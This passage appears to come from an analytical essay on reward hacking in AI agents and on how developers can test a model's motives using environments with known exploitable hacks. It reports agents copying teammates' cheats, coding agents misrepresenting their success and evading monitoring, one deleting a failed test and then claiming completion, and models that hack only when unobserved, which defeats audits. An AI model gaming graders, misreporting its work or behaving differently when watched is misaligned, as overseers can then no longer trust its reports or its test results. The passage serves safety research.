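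A low rate of cheating may depend on circumstances that the test doesn't vary. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Seeing a teammate's message doesn't change the grader, so the cheats must have been in the rewarded set even when the agents weren't using them.

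Some of this behavior also occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete.

### Using known hacks to test motives

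A developer who knows an environment's rewarded set knows which behaviors training there could reinforce directly, and whether a model that wants only reward would have an advantage over one that wants to do the task. To predict what the model will learn, the developer also needs to know which episodes the model sampled, how the prompt presented them, and what the rest of its training rewarded, and even then several motives could still fit the evidence.

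The rewarded set is more useful for choosing tests. Suppose that a model that wants to do the task uses an available hack 1% of the time, and a model that wants reward uses it 50% of the time. If a model passes up the hack in ten independent tests, the result is

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.50}\right)^{10} \approx 930$$

times as likely for the first kind of model as for the second. If the environment has no hack within reach, both kinds behave the same way, and a thousand tests would not favor either explanation. Motive tests therefore need environments with known false acceptances, which are exactly what a developer tries to keep out of training.

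The calculation fails for a model that recognizes the test. A model that hacks only when it expects nobody to find out could also pass up the hack 99% of the time, so the ten results would be no less likely than for a model that wants to do the task. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal how misaligned the models in its cybersecurity incidents were. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. That kind of test might catch a model like Hacker-Opus, which gave little sign of its motives in ordinary tests without a clear grader.
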